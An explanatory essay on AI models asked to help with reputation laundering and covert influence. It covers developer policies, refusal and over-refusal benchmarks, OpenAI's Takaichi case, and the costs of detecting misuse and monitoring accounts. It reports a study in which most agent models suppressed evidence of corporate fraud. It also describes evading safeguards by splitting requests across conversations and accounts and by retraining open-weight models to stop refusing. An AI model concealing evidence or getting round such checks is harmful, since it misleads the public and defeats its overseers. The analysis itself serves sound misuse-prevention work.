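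Suppose a user asks a model for articles about a company and attaches a folder of files. One is an incident report about contaminated water that reached the river in March, and another is an email from a manager who wants nothing to leave the company before a permit hearing. The files are evidence of wrongdoing and concealment, but the model still has to infer that the articles are part of the concealment. The user may be a junior employee who attached the whole folder without reading it, or the company may have reported the spill after the manager wrote the email. Suspicion is more justified if the articles are due in the week of the hearing.

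Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should treat the text in attachments as information, not instructions. If the manager's email ordered everyone to keep quiet about the spill, the model would not have to obey, but it could use the order as evidence if it noticed the email. A model that searches the folder for facts about clinics and scholarships may miss the incident report, much as a claim checker that searches for trees misses a solvent spill.

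A user might ask for articles that appear to be written by a retired teacher, a nurse and a fisherman, none of whom exist. The deception is in the instructions, so the model can recognise it without knowing whether the company caused a spill. It can't conclude that there was one, since companies with clean records fake public support too. The request has few innocent explanations, but the names could be test data for a website or characters in a novel, and the model can ask.

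A company that asks a model for articles after a spill is engaged in crisis communication if it has admitted the spill and links to its statement, even when it hopes people will read the articles instead of the statement. But a user can invent an admission. A model with web access can check whether the statement is on the company's site, though it can't easily tell whether the statement admits the full extent of the spill.

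Someone laundering a reputation can turn the worst of these requests into the harmless one by leaving out the attachments and adding the false names by hand. Recognising intent therefore works mainly against people who are careless or who explain their whole plan to a chatbot as they would to a colleague. Such people are common, and the prompts that OpenAI has published include staffing instructions, budgets and progress reports.

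### What the developers forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules for their users and a separate document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's rules on covert campaigns are more detailed. Its *Usage Policy* forbids fake personas, accounts, news outlets and organisations that mislead people about who is speaking or how many people agree, including sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews. Users may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence the public or officials, or seed search engines and AI systems with material that misrepresents its origin or independence. They also may not build or sell tools for any of these activities.

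These rules would clearly cover the invented writers who placed articles for Iranian operators. The websites that Clock Tower X made for Israel are a harder case. Each page carried a label naming the sponsor, but the sites had their own names and themes, so whether they misrepresented their independence is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's policy applies to what people do with its products, so a mining company may use them like anyone else. Anthropic can agree different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

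OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter on this subject. They forbid using the company's services to manipulate or deceive people, and list "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Apart from election interference, they don't name covert influence operations, and they don't mention concealing risks from the public, so the ban on deceit has to cover both. They also forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, that could rule out a letter a company sends to a regulator under its own name, even though such a letter deceives nobody.

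OpenAI once restricted kinds of text rather than purposes. In February 2021, according to its change log, it clarified that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone could see what a product wrote, but it also stopped a bakery from using such a product to advertise its bread. A ban on deceit allows that use, but someone has to work out what each user is trying to do.

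### What the developers ask of their models

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model was to assume the best intentions when a request was ambiguous. A user who typed "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully buy shares, and a user who wanted a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the business. The model could explain to a shopkeeper how shoplifters work, although a thief could get the same explanation by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI regarded such deception as misuse by the user and would respond by acting against the account.

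The same version forbade content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allowed persuasion aimed at a broad audience. It would have allowed ten cheerful articles for the whole district, but not articles that play on the fears of young mothers downstream to turn them against a mayor who wants to close the mine.

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and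 other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This could help a model connect a request for articles with a conversation about a spill the week before.

The revision also warns against reading too much into people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its criticism of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The passage is about paternalism. For example, a model may warn a user who is about to send an angry email, but should not overrule them. Laundering raises a different problem, because the user knows what the articles are for and the readers are the ones who need protecting. The habit of taking people at their word, which is respectful in the email case, makes a model easy to fool when the request is for laundering.

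OpenAI's red lines, its most basic commitments, did not change. One is that it will not let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, and the mine with a spill in its files is a hard case.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, because the help is so dangerous, and should grant others even if most senders have bad motives, because the help can do little harm. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives one of the constitution's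 examples. Someone who asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed probably wants to avoid an accident, so Claude should answer. A request for instructions for making such a gas at home is more likely to have a harmful purpose, so Claude should hesitate.

By this reasoning, Claude should write the ten articles when the request comes without context, because nearly all the senders are honest and ten articles do limited harm. With the incident report, the likely senders are instead people who have evidence of a concealed spill and want good publicity anyway.

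The constitution's strict honesty standards apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay requested by a user does not count as a lie by Claude. Claude must still weigh the harm the essay may do to others. If Claude finds evidence of misconduct, it may raise concerns or decline to continue, but for now Anthropic wants it to rule out reporting people to outsiders without permission. A Claude model that found the incident report could refuse to write the articles but should not email the regulator.

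These rules don't specify when an omission makes a true article misleading, or how strong the evidence must be before a model treats a customer as a suspect. A model that requires proof will help almost every launderer, but acting on weak evidence will lead it to insult many innocent press officers.

### Tests of refusal

Researchers usually test refusal by sending models openly harmful requests. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) tested 13 models with DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation operation could use in British elections, along with 50 harmless requests. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused the malicious requests also refused harmless ones about elections, so they seem to have reacted to the subject more than to the purpose. They were also more likely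 to refuse requests for content from a right-wing perspective.

AgentHarm, a test published later in 2024, gave models software tools and 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including disinformation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the requests, GPT-4o about half and Mistral Large 2 almost none. All three models are now old. The differences between them suggest that refusal depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and a launderer can try different models to find one that complies.

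Other tests measure the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, consists of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright. OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 harmless prompts that look like ones a model should reject. The models it tested that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. A model's refusal rate on harmful requests is therefore hard to interpret without its rate on similar harmless ones.

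*I Must Delete the Evidence* (2026) is closer to the case of the mine with a spill, because it tests concealment on behalf of a company. It put 16 recent models into a simulated company as agents that could take actions as well as write. Most of them chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits, although some resisted. These models had the evidence in front of them, so better intent recognition alone would not have helped.

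The greenwashing experiment by Chuang and colleagues is also relevant, although it was not designed to test refusal. GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting even though the researchers openly asked it to greenwash, and a company would not need to state that purpose.

A direct test would keep the request the same and change only the context, as in the four versions of the mine's request, and count how often a model refuses, asks a question, mentions the spill or just writes the articles. About 400 varied requests for each context would be enough to estimate these rates to within five percentage points. A good model would respond very differently when the context included the invented names than when it included the public admission. A model that wrote everything and one that refused everything about mines would both show no difference between contexts, although the second would score very well on a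 test containing only harmful requests.

### A refusal and its sequel

In the best-documented refusal in a real campaign, ChatGPT declined to help the user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. According to OpenAI, operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, email complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents, stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings, use American tariffs to distract from relations with China, and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

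ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. The purpose was easy to recognise because the user had explained it and had also proposed using fake email accounts. The sixth part of the plan is the clearest example of reputation laundering, but it would have looked harmless by itself, because a tour operator could also ask for a few warm comments about Inner Mongolia.

The refusal did not stop the campaign. At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The report followed the structure of the plan but left out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None of this material seems to have come from OpenAI's models. Elsewhere the user mentioned locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI did not establish that they produced the cartoons.

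The campaign had little visible effect. No video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The removals probably hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal, which delayed the operators by at most two weeks and made their work somewhat less convenient.

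One published refusal can't show how often models refuse, because OpenAI chooses which cases to report. It learned of this one because the user kept coming back. ChatGPT also edited the same user's status reports on other covert operations. It wrote posts for Rwanda's ruling party and articles defending an alleged cult leader, and neither request had to state a hostile aim.

### The gray zone

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, changing code or building a website. By then the company had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, and a meaningful share of their activity was in this zone.

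The clearest example comes from hacking, where Russian-speaking criminals asked ChatGPT for malicious software and it refused. They then asked for components, such as code that reads a browser's stored data or monitors a computer's clipboard. Honest programmers write such code too, and the criminals probably assembled the components elsewhere.

A laundering campaign is even easier to split into separate requests, because combining the pieces takes little expertise. One conversation produces the ten articles about the mine, another a short biography of a retired teacher who loves fishing, and a third 50 friendly comments on an article about a clinic. Each request could come from a novelist, a charity or somebody testing a website. The only malicious step is publishing the articles under the teacher's name and the comments under 50 others, which doesn't require a model.

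OpenAI looks for patterns in what people do over time rather than judging isolated exchanges. These patterns can include information that isn't available to a model in a conversation. In one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords.

### How many alarms are right

Even a good check that judges each request on its own would produce mostly false alarms, because laundering is rare among the millions of ordinary requests for publicity. If 50 of 10,000 publicity requests serve laundering, a check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 40 laundering requests and 199 ordinary ones.

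| | Laundering | Ordinary publicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every 10,000 requests are for reputation laundering, and that a check flags 40 of them along with 2% of the other requests. Only 40 of its 239 flags, or about 17%, would be right. The share is low for the same reason as in the greenwashing detectors, which is that the thing being looked for is rare. The check would have to cut its false alarms from 2% to 0.4% before half its flags were right. If laundering made up one request in 2,000 instead of one in 200, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. Nobody outside the AI companies could easily measure the real share of laundering requests.

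A company can do much better by looking at whole accounts. Suppose 50 of 10,000 accounts belong to launderers, every account sends ten requests, and all of a launderer's ten requests serve the campaign. If the company investigates only accounts with three or more flags, it will find nearly all 50 launderers and about nine honest users. About 85% of the accounts it investigates would belong to launderers, although the check on each request is no better than before.

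This calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are independent, but real mistakes cluster. The press officer of an honest mining company sends similar requests all week, and a check that wrongly flags one of them will probably wrongly flag most. Launderers can also spread their requests across accounts. If one of them opens ten accounts and sends one laundering request and nine ordinary ones from each, each account has only about a 1% chance of collecting three flags.

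Some operators already divide their work like this. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that each stuck to one kind of task, such as browser extensions or server settings. Many were active in the same narrow time windows, which helped show they belonged together. To catch such groups, a company has to compare accounts, as researchers do on social media. Anthropic's policy forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts and opening a new account to get around a ban.

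### The price of watching accounts

To find patterns across months of conversations, a company has to keep them and let software, and sometimes employees, go through them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and quarrels with their employers. The person who uploads the mine's incident report may be an engineer drafting a complaint to the regulator, and a system that looks for concealed spills would flag the engineer along with the publicist. An engineer who feared that somebody might read the file might not write the complaint.

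False alarms make the loss of privacy worse. At the rates in the example, staff who review flagged requests would read the conversations of about five honest people for each launderer. Checking whole accounts affects fewer honest people, but staff see far more of each person's life.

Both companies monitor use to enforce their rules, and OpenAI says its monitoring is subject to privacy safeguards and clear review processes. Its users can appeal decisions they think are mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Reviewing each ban for ten minutes would take more than 160 full-time staff, so software presumably makes many of the decisions. The total covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many accounts belonged to covert campaigns or how many bans were mistakes.

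Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations among seven areas of harm, reports that the company also shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This helps other companies find an operation that uses several models. Sharing with "authorities" may alarm a dissident whose government has paid for the laundering, so it matters which authorities a company means.

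Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company does not keep their prompts. Hospitals have good reasons to want this, but a public relations firm might want it to conceal its work. When the company keeps no prompts, it has to rely on the model to recognise the purpose of a request during the conversation.

### Refusing, asking, adding and complying

Refusal is appropriate when the instructions themselves contain the deception, such as the invented names, because the model doesn't have to guess at a motive and honest users lose very little. If the model refused every request that the check flagged, it would turn away five honest users for each launderer, and the launderer could reword the request or try another model. The 2025 Model Spec describes a useful middle course in its example of a user who wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, where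 the model declines the forgery and offers help with the claim. For the mine, the model would decline to write as the retired teacher and offer to write the articles under the company's name.

The model might ask who will appear as the author, and whether the company has disclosed the spill described in the attached report. An honest user only has to send one more message. A launderer can lie, and the model will usually have no way to check. But the question may alert a junior employee who had not opened the report to the spill, and a lie leaves a record that an investigator can compare with the user's later requests. Asking everybody would be tiresome, so the model should ask only when something in the context calls for it, and otherwise write the articles.

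Adding the missing facts to each article is less effective than it sounds, because the user could delete a paragraph about the spill in seconds. The model might also publish something false or confidential, since an internal report can be a draft or can name injured workers. It should tell the user what it has added and why, because adding the paragraph secretly would deceive them. The addition matters more if the model is an agent that posts the articles itself, because it can then refuse to publish a page that claims a clean record, and deleting a paragraph would not undo that refusal.

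When an answer leaves the purpose of a request in doubt, complying with limits will often be the best choice. The model can write about the clinic and the scholarships, leave out any claim about the river or the company's environmental care, and name the company as the source. That deprives a launderer of the most misleading sentences and barely affects an honest press officer. It doesn't prevent flooding, because ten accurate articles about the clinic can still be used for it.

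After a model has complied with a request, the developer can still review the account and act. Clumsy refusals may make this harder by showing operators which words to avoid. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead when the user returned with a status report. A company can't knowingly write propaganda to study the propagandist, but it has some reason to refuse clear cases and leave doubtful ones to investigators.

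Developers train many open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without an account, a log or a reviewer. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. That gap matters for difficult research but hardly matters for writing ten articles about a clinic, since even the much weaker GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda.
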